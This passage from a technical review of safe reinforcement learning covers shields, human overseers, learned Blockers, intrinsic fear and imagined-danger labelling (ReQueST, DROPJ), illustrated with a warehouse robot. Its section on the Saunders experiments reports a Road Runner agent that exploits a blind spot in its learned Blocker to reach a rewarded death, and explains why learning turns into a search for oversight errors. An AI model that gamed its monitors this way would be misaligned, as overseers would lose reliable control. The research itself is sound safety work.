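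Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee for the whole program, because the search can miss states where the certificate fails and the ensemble only roughly estimates the model's uncertainty. The tasks have two to four state variables, and they say that learning a good enough model of a more complex system would take far more data. The tasks also suit a learned model because a pole obeys the same physics on both sides of its permitted angle, so what the model learns on the safe side carries over to the unsafe side. A model trained only on a level floor would have no comparable basis for predicting a drop.

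### Shields that learn from failures

If designers can't specify what is unsafe, a shield can learn it from failures, but only after those failures have happened. Luo and Ma argue that, for this reason, methods that learn about safety by comparing safe and unsafe trajectories cannot avoid all violations during training.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept this and aim only to keep the agent from repeating a mistake. Their shield is a table to which the agent adds the state and action that caused each catastrophe. The shield then blocks that action in that state. They tested it in a grid world where some squares occasionally contained lava that the agent couldn't see. Each arrangement of lava represented a different kind of accident, so experience with one didn't help with another. The agent with the table never repeated a mistake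 and was the only one that consistently learned the best route. The same learning algorithm without a table mostly learned to stand still. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group.

The method assumes that states are discrete, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent is told which action was the mistake. The last assumption is strong, because blocking the final action is useless if the mistake came earlier, as it can on ice. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that running a simulator backwards could identify the mistake, or that experts could identify it, as they do after aviation accidents.

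Even with perfect labels, a robot that uses a table must fall many times to learn where the edge is. If it divides a 20-metre edge into 5 cm sections and distinguishes ten speeds, the table has 4,000 combinations of place and speed, and the robot must fall once for each dangerous one. A neural network could generalize from a few falls to the rest, but Shperberg and colleagues note that it could also forget a known mistake and allow it again.

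Other learned shields estimate danger several steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from a shield that looks only one or a few steps ahead to train a critic, which estimates the probability that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely. This made training in a navigation simulator considerably safer but didn't guarantee safety. *RECREG* (2026) can also learn a safety critic directly, with a proof that the estimate converges. Convergence alone doesn't limit the harm done before the estimate is accurate. Some shields check actions by simulating ahead in a world model's internal state. The Blocker of Saunders and colleagues learns from a human overseer's decisions to block actions.

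The methods divide the three parts of hazard knowledge between designers and data as follows:

| Method | Boundary | Consequence | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Supplied by the rule and the abstraction | Not needed | Supplied by the rule |
| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | First safe states supplied, the rest learned | Not needed | Supplied as a threshold |
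| ActSafe (As and colleagues) and SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Safe starting policies supplied, the rest learned | Learned only where the agent goes | Supplied as costs and a budget |
| Penalty (Thomas and colleagues) | Unsafe states supplied, the actions leading to them learned | Replaced by a trap | Supplied by the test and the penalty |
| Barrier certificate (Luo and Ma) | Unsafe states and a safe policy supplied, points of no return learned | Not needed | Supplied by the set of unsafe states |
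| Table of mistakes (Shperberg and colleagues) | Learned from one catastrophe at a time | Not needed | Supplied as a label after each mistake |

All of these methods except the table of mistakes try to keep the agent away from the hazard, so the better they work, the less the agent's world model learns about the hazard's consequences.

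## Experiments in which people block dangerous actions

Shields, barrier certificates and known safe regions all require someone to specify beforehand what is dangerous or what is safe. Often nobody can, but a person watching a robot would still see that it was about to drive off a dock. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used three Atari games to test whether such a person could keep an agent from ever causing a catastrophe while it learned, and whether a program could then take over from the person. Several later experiments build on their design.

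### A person between the agent and the game

At each step the agent proposes an action, and the overseer sees it together with the current state of the game. If the action is acceptable, the overseer lets it through. If it would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.

The system stores each state and proposed action along with the human overseer's decision. The researchers use these records to train the Blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer. Once the Blocker performs well on decisions held back from training, it replaces the overseer.

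For each proposed action, the Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. They chose entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*, usually by touching the pursuing Coyote. All three are locally avoidable, so the overseer had to recognize imminent danger but didn't need to play well. When the Blocker intervened in *Pong*, it moved the paddle up. In *Space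 Invaders*, it kept the agent's move but removed the shot, and in *Road Runner*, it made the agent choose again.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, slowing the games down and watching for about four hours per game. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

### Two successes and a loophole

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt at a catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

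*Road Runner* was harder because an agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way: it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, presumably because that position looks different from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

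The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used for training, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight (0.005) but would still mean about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

The *Road Runner* agent exploited errors in its Blocker for the same reason a planner exploits errors in its world model. The agent scored higher whenever a mistake let it gain points by dying, so ordinary learning became a search for such mistakes. A Blocker can look reliable for millions of steps before an agent finds one.

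### Why the penalty alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but could still take the catastrophic actions. In all three games, these agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate that didn't seem to be falling to zero. This happened even in Pong and *Road Runner*, where the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode and so should have stopped it after its first few catastrophes.

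The explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from examples that no longer appear in its training data. ("Catastrophic" refers to the severity of the forgetting, not to accidents.) An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops collecting examples of it. Its network keeps training on new data, which can gradually undo the avoidance.

To test this, the researchers took a supervised agent that had mastered Pong and counted how often it still attempted the forbidden move. The agent normally picks its actions at random from learned probabilities, so the attempts could have been bad luck. The researchers therefore switched the randomness and the learning off separately. The attempts per episode were:

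| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions picked at random from learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always taken | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, removing the randomness increased its attempts at catastrophic actions. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts, with or without the randomness. In an agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, long after the agent had mastered the game. An agent that must keep learning therefore needs a Blocker permanently.

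Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described the problem using a simple game. The player earns more the higher it climbs a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard learning agent soon found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always climbing and fell again.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within k steps. After each catastrophe, the k states that led up to it go into a permanent danger store, and earlier states go into a safe store. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, however rare catastrophes have become. When the agent estimates the value of an action, it aims for

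r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Lipton and colleagues proved that this costs little if the best policy seldom goes near danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, the loss in average reward is at most λε.

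On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the fear network with k = 5 sometimes warned too late to save the pole, so the researchers used k = 20. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, agents lost fewer lives with intrinsic fear. In *Seaquest*, another Atari game, they lost about as many as without it but scored more points.

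Intrinsic fear keeps a record of catastrophes that have already happened, and someone or something must recognize them as catastrophes afterwards. The warehouse robot has never fallen, so its record of dangerous states would be empty. An overseer could fill the record without a fall, because each blocked action marks a state as dangerous before anything goes wrong.

### How a careful agent makes the overseer's work longer

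Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

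The value of ρ was low because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to attempt the move only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples to teach the Blocker one simple rule about a paddle would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

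The safer an agent already is when a person starts overseeing it, the fewer examples of danger it provides. The warehouse robot is an extreme case, because an overseer who had watched it all year would have had no actions to block at the edge.

The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in *Space Invaders*. The agent started on the left, and once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never reached the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would need 70 hours to see enough attempts to shoot all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, they estimated that an overseer would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had reached all the rooms with ledges.

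They also suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes while a person is still watching. This would reduce ρ, but each attempt gives the overseer a chance to make a mistake. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) bounds violations during training in terms of how often the overseer acts wrongly and how often they fail to step in. If an overseer has an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous action, the chance that at least one of 120 attempts gets through is about 70%.

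Checking the Blocker can take longer than training it. By the 3/n rule for zero failures, it would have to block 30,000 test attempts in a row for us to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Even at the untrained Pong agent's rate of attempts, a person would need about 46 days to label that many. The result would apply only to attempts like those in the test, and the *Road Runner* agent succeeded with a different kind.

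### Adding a world model

Saunders and colleagues used agents without world models. They suggested that an agent with a good world model might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, just as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to. Two later projects combined a Blocker with a learned world model, but for more modest purposes.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used the world model to speed up learning, which leaves the agent less time to make mistakes. They tested two small grid worlds, one with squares on fire and the other an island surrounded by water. The world model first learned from 50 episodes of random moves. A planner then used it for 150 episodes, and its successful runs gave an ordinary learning agent a head start for the remaining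 1,000. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps at the start, and the Blocker took over after that. The catastrophes during training were:

| | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Neither world model nor Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Blocker only | 54 | 157 |
| World model only | 49 | 100 |
| Both | 7 | 22 |

Prakash and colleagues also report that the planner's data produced a more accurate Blocker. On the island, after 1,000 steps of human oversight, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 78% for a Blocker trained on data from an agent without a world model. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since the two Blockers caught similar shares of dangerous actions (98% for the planner's and 98.5% for the other, averaged over the four amounts of training data tried). The island Blocker trained after 1,000 steps caught every dangerous action in its test data, yet the agent it supervised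 still entered the water 22 times. The researchers acknowledge that blocking every unsafe action is especially difficult in states the agent has never encountered.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the world model to give the Blocker more warning. A Blocker that looks only at the next action is enough on a dry dock, but on ice it reacts too late. Their method, MBHI, works as follows before each action:

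1. Four learned world models each predict what will happen over the next few steps, up to ten, if the agent continues with its current policy.
2. Four Blockers score every predicted step for danger.
3. If the highest average score exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one.

The overseers labelled only the obstacle as unsafe and didn't have to judge how early the agent must brake. MBHI got that information from the world models, which can learn about braking anywhere. Similarly, the warehouse robot could learn in an aisle how far it slides on ice and combine this with a person's judgment that crossing the edge is forbidden.

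Xu and colleagues tested this with a puck that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. One version of the puck could stop at once. The other had a top speed of 0.025 units per step but could slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needed about 0.16 units to stop. At top speed it covered 0.25 units in ten steps, so a ten-step prediction left enough room to stop. A method like that of Saunders and colleagues, which used the same Blocker without predictions, kept the first puck safe but failed with the second. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either. In tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged walker, MBHI had fewer catastrophes than the other method but did not eliminate them.

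To prevent forgetting, MBHI keeps safe and unsafe experience in separate stores, much like Lipton and colleagues' method, and trains on equal amounts of each. To fill the unsafe store, Xu and colleagues had to make the agent more dangerous. They started it near the obstacle in some episodes and withheld the penalty for collisions so that it would not learn to avoid the obstacle too quickly. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the warehouse it would mean placing a reckless robot at the edge of the dock. With these changes, a person needed three to five hours per task, at about 0.1 seconds per judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that old records of catastrophes could reduce this work.

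### Learning from takeovers

Recent work has moved on to real robots and cars, where a person usually takes the controls instead of just rejecting an action. A takeover warns the agent and shows it what to do instead. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ground vehicle this way without writing a reward function. Their program gives the person's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1, then spreads these values to the states that lead up to the takeover. The vehicle learned to drive in the real world within a practical training time.

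In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a human overseer a forecast of the agent's path. If the overseer steps in, the method applies the same correction to the next L predicted states and trains the agent on all of them, so the agent learns about dangerous states it never entered. L must be large enough to cover many of those states, but if it is too large, the correction may be wrong for the later ones. For example, steering gently to the left may be right when a robot is three metres from the edge of a dock, but at half a metre it may need to brake hard. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the method reduced the number of demonstrations people had to give.

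Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, add written warnings to the last second before each takeover, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Their overseer was a rule-based program with full access to a driving simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well human takeovers would work. The warnings increased the average time to collision (the distance to a road user ahead divided by the closing speed) from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. After three rounds of the full method, the car completed 73.7% of test routes without a violation, up from 64.8%. The best training mix contained 20% takeover data, and takeover data alone gave the worst results of the mixes tried.

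The largest of these data sets comes from human drivers. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. Drivers often reacted late or took over when the car's plan was reasonable, so copying them can teach the car to brake late or to abandon good manoeuvres. The researchers therefore generated versions of each correction that began up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and variations on the car's own plans. A separate network ranked these candidates, and the best one replaced the recorded driving as a training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher.

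They tested the new model on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model handled 70.9% of them without a collision or other failure, a model that copied the drivers directly handled 75.3%, and the new one handled 81.6%. In scenes where another car cut in, the model that copied the drivers did slightly worse than the original (84.9% against 86.9%). The other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

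Takeovers are also an unreliable sign of danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A Blocker trained on such records could learn to treat slow progress as danger. When a robot's failures are harmless, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends sometimes leaving it alone. After a few full demonstrations, the operator lets it explore within safety limits and helps again only after five failures in a row.

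Newer methods need less human work. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that detects when a robot isn't making progress and uses a memory of earlier interventions to guide it back towards a promising state. On real manipulation tasks, it needed 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns when to return control to the robot, but keeps a person ready to take over for safety. These programs therefore mainly save people the work of getting robots unstuck, and someone still has to watch for danger.

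### What a blocked action does not teach

Suppose the warehouse robot heads for the edge of the dock and an overseer stops it. The block marks part of the boundary, because it labels driving forward at that spot as dangerous. It also conveys the valuation, because the overseer has judged the outcome unacceptable. But it doesn't convey the consequence, because the next recorded state is the result of stopping, not of falling.

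The world model can learn something false if engineers record blocked actions carelessly. Saunders and colleagues note that frequent blocking in effect changes the game's transition function. If engineers pair the robot's proposed action with the state that followed, the model will learn that driving at the edge makes the robot stop, which is true only while the overseer or Blocker is working. Engineers can avoid this by recording the action the robot actually carried out, but the model then has no data about driving over the edge.

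A block also doesn't show how bad the outcome would have been. The Blocker in *Road Runner* always left the agent at least one action, the one with the lowest danger score. These scores measure how likely an action is to be catastrophic, not how much harm it would do, so if overseers have always blocked both scraping a shelf and going over the edge, the two scores might be nearly equal. Saunders and colleagues suggested that overseers could also explain what makes an action catastrophic. Gao and colleagues do something similar by adding warnings before a takeover that name the collision to avoid. At the dock, the robot could be warned that it would fall.

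## Experiments in which people judge imagined dangers

A person who blocks actions in real time sees only the dangers the agent approaches, so a careful agent provides few examples. A world model can generate more, such as a video of the warehouse robot driving towards the edge of the dock. A person could mark the video as dangerous while the real robot stayed where it was. Whether this supplies the missing knowledge depends on what the video shows when the robot reaches the edge.

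### How ReQueST composes its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It assumes that a user can recognize good and unsafe states but that each answer costs effort. It has three stages:

1. The program records behaviour in the environment and trains a generative model of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The model's probability for a trajectory is the probability of its first state times the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it.
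2. The program composes new trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label is worth a fixed number of points, so the networks together serve as a reward model.
3. The agent plans with the dynamics model and the reward model.

In one test, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks assign a step an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

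The second stage repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. In each round, the program composes four trajectories, each of which maximizes a different objective J:

- the disagreement between the networks, because a label there is likely to change their predictions
- the predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours
- the predicted reward with its sign reversed, which produces dangerous behaviour that ordinary records seldom contain
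- the distance from trajectories that the person has already labelled

For the warehouse robot, the second objective might produce a video of the shortcut across the open corner of the dock. The person would see this plan before the robot tried it.

A search that maximizes J alone can produce trajectories that make no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

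where p(τ) is the generative model's probability for the trajectory and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ = 0, the states in a question need not follow from one another. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the opposite extreme, in which every new state must be the one that the dynamics model predicts.

### A perfect score on a small map

The main safety test took place on a square with sides of length 1, containing a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner farthest from the trap. In the final test, it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the user judged only places the agent had visited in training, either at random or while pursuing reward. The reward models from these methods detected none of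 the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The test was easier than these figures suggest. Reddy and colleagues simulated the user with a program that looked up each position on the true map. They also programmed in the dynamics rather than learning them. The next position was the current position plus the velocity, with some noise.

With λ = 0, each question consisted of a single step from the starting corner to a new position. The agent could move at most 0.01 per step, so it would need more than 140 steps to cross the square diagonally, but a question could place it in the trap after just one. Reddy and colleagues describe the set-up as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should work best and λ = ∞ should not succeed.

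The result shows that labels can teach an agent about a danger it has never encountered, provided that the program can depict the danger. This was easy here because each state was a pair of coordinates, so the program could request a label for any point on the square. With camera images, the program must learn what a place looks like before it can request a label for it. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, so Reddy and colleagues trained the image generator on all ten digits to enable it to draw the missing ones.

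Reddy and colleagues did learn the dynamics in a third experiment, a car-racing video game seen from above, where λ = ∞ worked best. Questions that minimized the predicted reward showed the car driving off the road as fast as it could, and removing these questions hurt the results more than removing any other kind. But the dynamics model was trained on random driving, which can itself leave the road. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data may involve visiting unsafe states, and argue that the visits need not be repeated for each new task because many tasks can reuse the same model. That doesn't help an agent that must avoid even one visit. They also suggest training the model on safe expert demonstrations or on records of past failures.

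### Real people at a simulated cliff

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human demonstrations and human judges. The agent saw a 3D arena through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version the arena had no walls, and walking off the edge ended the episode.

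Twenty contractors each explored the arena by keyboard for eight hours. The researchers told them to visit every part of it, including the edges, and to view it from many angles without falling off. The contractors produced 15,000 recordings, with about 10 million frames in total. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to predict future frames from past frames and actions.

Judging the imagined behaviour took another 10 person-hours. Contractors watched generated clips of 50 frames and used the mouse to draw a curve under each, higher when the agent was closer to an apple. If the agent got too close to the edge or fell off, they had to drop the curve to its lowest value at once. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from actions that the researchers' program chose to maximise or minimise the predicted reward. A second network learned to predict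 the curve's height from a single frame.

The agent generated 128 random plans of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the plan with the highest predicted reward, then planned again.

For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent that received a penalty for each fall. It learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent fell 3 to 20 times less often during training and collected two apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its episodes.

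Contractors' mistakes caused all the falls in ReQueST's training, and the reported figures imply at least 45 falls in each arena. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Falls did no harm in this experiment, but if people had to drive a real robot along a real dock for 160 hours, the whole method could be no safer than their driving.

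### Imagining the edge without imagining the fall

The main world model's training data included some falls because of the contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole procedure. They trained a new world model, generated new clips and had contractors draw new curves. The new agent's safety did not differ significantly from the original's.

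Of all the experiments with ReQueST, this run comes closest to the situation of an agent that has never had an accident. It worked even though the world model had no example of a fall, probably because no part of the method needed one. The contractors already knew what happens to someone who walks off a cliff, so they marked the approach to the edge as bad in the curves. The world model only had to predict that walking forward brings the edge closer, and the safe recordings covered that well.

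Imagining the edge is therefore a different task from imagining the fall. A model can learn to imagine the edge from safe data if someone has been close enough to record it. The contractors' marks then show where the boundary is and how bad it is to cross it, so the agent can avoid the fall without knowing its consequence. Removing the falls may also have changed the data less than it seems, because each episode ended as soon as the agent went over the edge, and even the unfiltered recordings contained little about what comes next.

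A second version of the arena shows the same pattern with a less visible hazard. The distance between two red blocks signalled the agent's reward, and touching either block counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode, and collected almost no apples. ReQueST's agent collected apples, and removing the unsafe recordings again made no significant difference to its safety. The contractors only had to mark closeness to a red block as bad, so the world model didn't need to represent how moving a block would affect the reward.

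The method depends on people being able to see when a state is nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Nothing visible changes gradually before the gripper opens, so a person can't mark the robot getting closer to danger. They suggest that a robot could practise by dropping plastic cups, in the hope that its world model would generalize to porcelain.

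The approach to a dock is visible, but the warehouse robot has never come within two metres of the edge. Its records are much less informative than the contractors' recordings, which showed the edge from many angles. Someone would have to drive the robot close to the edge by hand, or film it with another camera, before the model could depict the edge reliably.

Other features of the experiment made the edge easier to avoid. The reward network evaluated one frame at a time from a forward-facing camera, so it might not have detected the danger if the agent had backed towards the edge. The planner only generated plans in which the agent turned and then moved forward. The researchers also chose the reward network's settings by checking how well agents trained with them performed in the actual arena. They note that this would not be possible for a real-world task.

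A strip of frames marked as bad also offers limited protection if the frames beyond it aren't marked as bad. If the world model wrongly extended the floor past the edge and showed an apple there, the agent would lose about 10 points by crossing ten frames of marked edge. Rahtz and colleagues had added a bonus of 100 points for eating an apple, which would still be worth about 37 points after discounting if the agent ate it at the end of a 100-step plan. The planner would therefore choose to cross. People might not mark the area past the edge as bad, because they were told to give a neutral score to any clip too blurred to understand. The experiment didn't test this case, because the apples in the open always lay near the gate.

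The world model was too inaccurate to settle such questions. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. In principle, engineers could check an agent's safety by running it inside the world model before releasing it, but Rahtz and colleagues say their models were neither coherent nor accurate enough for this.

### Driving inside the simulator

ReQueST's search for informative clips is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) have a person look for them instead. In their method, DROPJ, the person drives a car inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys and deliberately visits unsafe states. The program cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A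 reward model learns from these answers, and the agent plans with it as in ReQueST.

The researchers tested DROPJ on the same car-racing game that Reddy and colleagues used, and counted driving on the grass or kerb as unsafe. A person needed about 5 minutes to drive ten episodes in the simulator and about 66 minutes to compare 500 pairs of clips. ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing to produce one 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its safest model.

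The reasons that people give for their preferences, which the researchers call justifications, determine how strongly each answer affects the reward model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Training moves P towards a target. If both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75, which P reaches when the first clip's reward is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. P can't reach 1 with any finite difference in reward, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so the model learns to treat them as equally bad.

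Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that such targets make the reward model prioritize safety. They argue that when the model is uncertain, targets further from 0.5 have a larger effect on it during training. This explains why the agent should become safer, but it doesn't guarantee that every unsafe plan will score below every safe one.

### Where DROPJ's knowledge of danger came from

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that DROPJ's training involved no unsafe states, while a standard reinforcement-learning agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. DROPJ's count starts only after they had built the simulator. To build it, they drove 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each in the actual game, mostly safely but sometimes taking unsafe actions on purpose to stand in for past failures.

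The researchers also recommend that recordings for real systems include failures, either past ones or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. For a hazard like a cliff, they would count being close to the cliff as the unsafe state, so that people could record it under controlled conditions. DROPJ doesn't show that a simulator trained only on safe driving can depict danger. Its simulator could show a car on the grass because the researchers had driven there. The 3D study is better evidence on that point, although it concerned an edge that the agent only had to approach.

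### Safety against speed

The justifications made the agent safer when it drove in the actual game. The clearest comparison is in an earlier paper by the same team, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues' *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. When every preference had a target of 1, whatever the reason for it, the car spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass and scored 2,423 points. Lowering the target to 0.75 for preferences unrelated to safety reduced the steps on the grass to 0.0% and the score to 2,097. This car slowed down for bends that the other version took too fast.

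Each figure is an average over ten episodes. Even if all ten were free of violations, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation in the next episode would be about 26%. Ten episodes are enough to compare two training methods, but far too few to show that an agent will never leave the road.

Most of the results depend on one person's answers. A second person labelled the same 600 pairs for DROPJ, and the agent trained on those answers scored 2,086 points and also stayed off the grass. Among the pairs both people judged, they disagreed on about 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. The disagreements over safe pairs matter less. DROPJ's results declined only a little when the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but its safety collapsed when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

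In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, people also named the worst hazard in each pair. Blocking an action doesn't show how bad the outcome would have been, so these judgments could supply that information. The researchers gave each hazard its own target, and small changes to the targets visibly affected the agent's driving. When they lowered the target for grass from 1 to 0.98 and left the others at 1, the agent hit very few potholes and no cars but drove on the grass more often.

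Setting a lower priority for one hazard can also increase another that people rank as highly as before. When the researchers lowered the target for collisions instead, the agent hit more cars, as they expected, but also slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

The agent also relied partly on appearances. It still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. A robot that had learned to avoid the edge of one dock might similarly fail to recognize a dock with different paint and lighting.

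### Errors that a label cannot correct

Suppose a person drives the warehouse robot inside a simulator trained on its year of deliveries. The person steers over the edge of the dock and finds that the floor continues. Anyone who knows the building would see that the simulator is wrong. But the person can only label the behaviour in the video, which doesn't change the simulator's prediction.

If the person marks the clip as unsafe, the reward model has to learn that this stretch of floor is bad. That may work if the frames show something distinctive, such as a painted line or the doors of a truck. If they look like an ordinary aisle, a reward model that judges single frames can't distinguish them from real aisles, which the person has marked as good. If the person skips the clip, the program learns nothing from it. In the DROPJ experiment, both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some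 because the simulator had produced images that made no sense and some because they were hard to judge for other reasons.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that separates the two kinds of error. Their agent learns a world model from a fixed set of records and a reward model from a person's preferences between simulated trajectories. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap between its performance and the best possible is at most

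A × C / √N + B / √M

Here N is the number of recorded transitions, M is the number of preferences, and A and B are constants that depend on the problem. C measures how poorly the records cover the best policy. Collecting more preferences from the person shrinks only the second term, so the first stays large if nobody has recorded the relevant states.

A poor world model also makes each answer less useful. According to Pace and colleagues, the number of preferences needed to bring the gap from the best performance down to ε grows in proportion to 1/(ε − e)², where e is the part of the gap that comes from the world model. If the target gap is 20 points, a world model that accounts for 10 of them requires four times as many preferences as a perfect one, and a model that accounts for 19 requires 400 times as many.

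This bound concerns performance, and the best route for the warehouse robot may well run through aisles that its records cover. If so, the first term can be small even if the model is wrong about the edge. The agent then avoids the edge because it is pessimistic about transitions that its records don't determine, not because of the person's answers. Those answers may never concern the edge, since the method avoids asking about regions where the world model is unreliable. In an experiment on a small artificial problem, asking about such regions wasted questions and led to worse results. ReQueST's search for low predicted rewards has the opposite aim, but it too can only show what its generative model can produce.

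People can therefore judge how good or bad an outcome is if the model can depict it. They can also mark where the danger begins if the model shows the approach to a hazard, as it did at the simulated cliff. These judgments don't change what the model predicts beyond that point. To correct a model that shows floor beyond the edge, engineers need evidence about the drop itself, such as recordings of objects falling from the dock, or a simulator in which a robot can go over the edge while an expert labels what it should have done.

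## Experiments with failures staged in simulation or practised elsewhere

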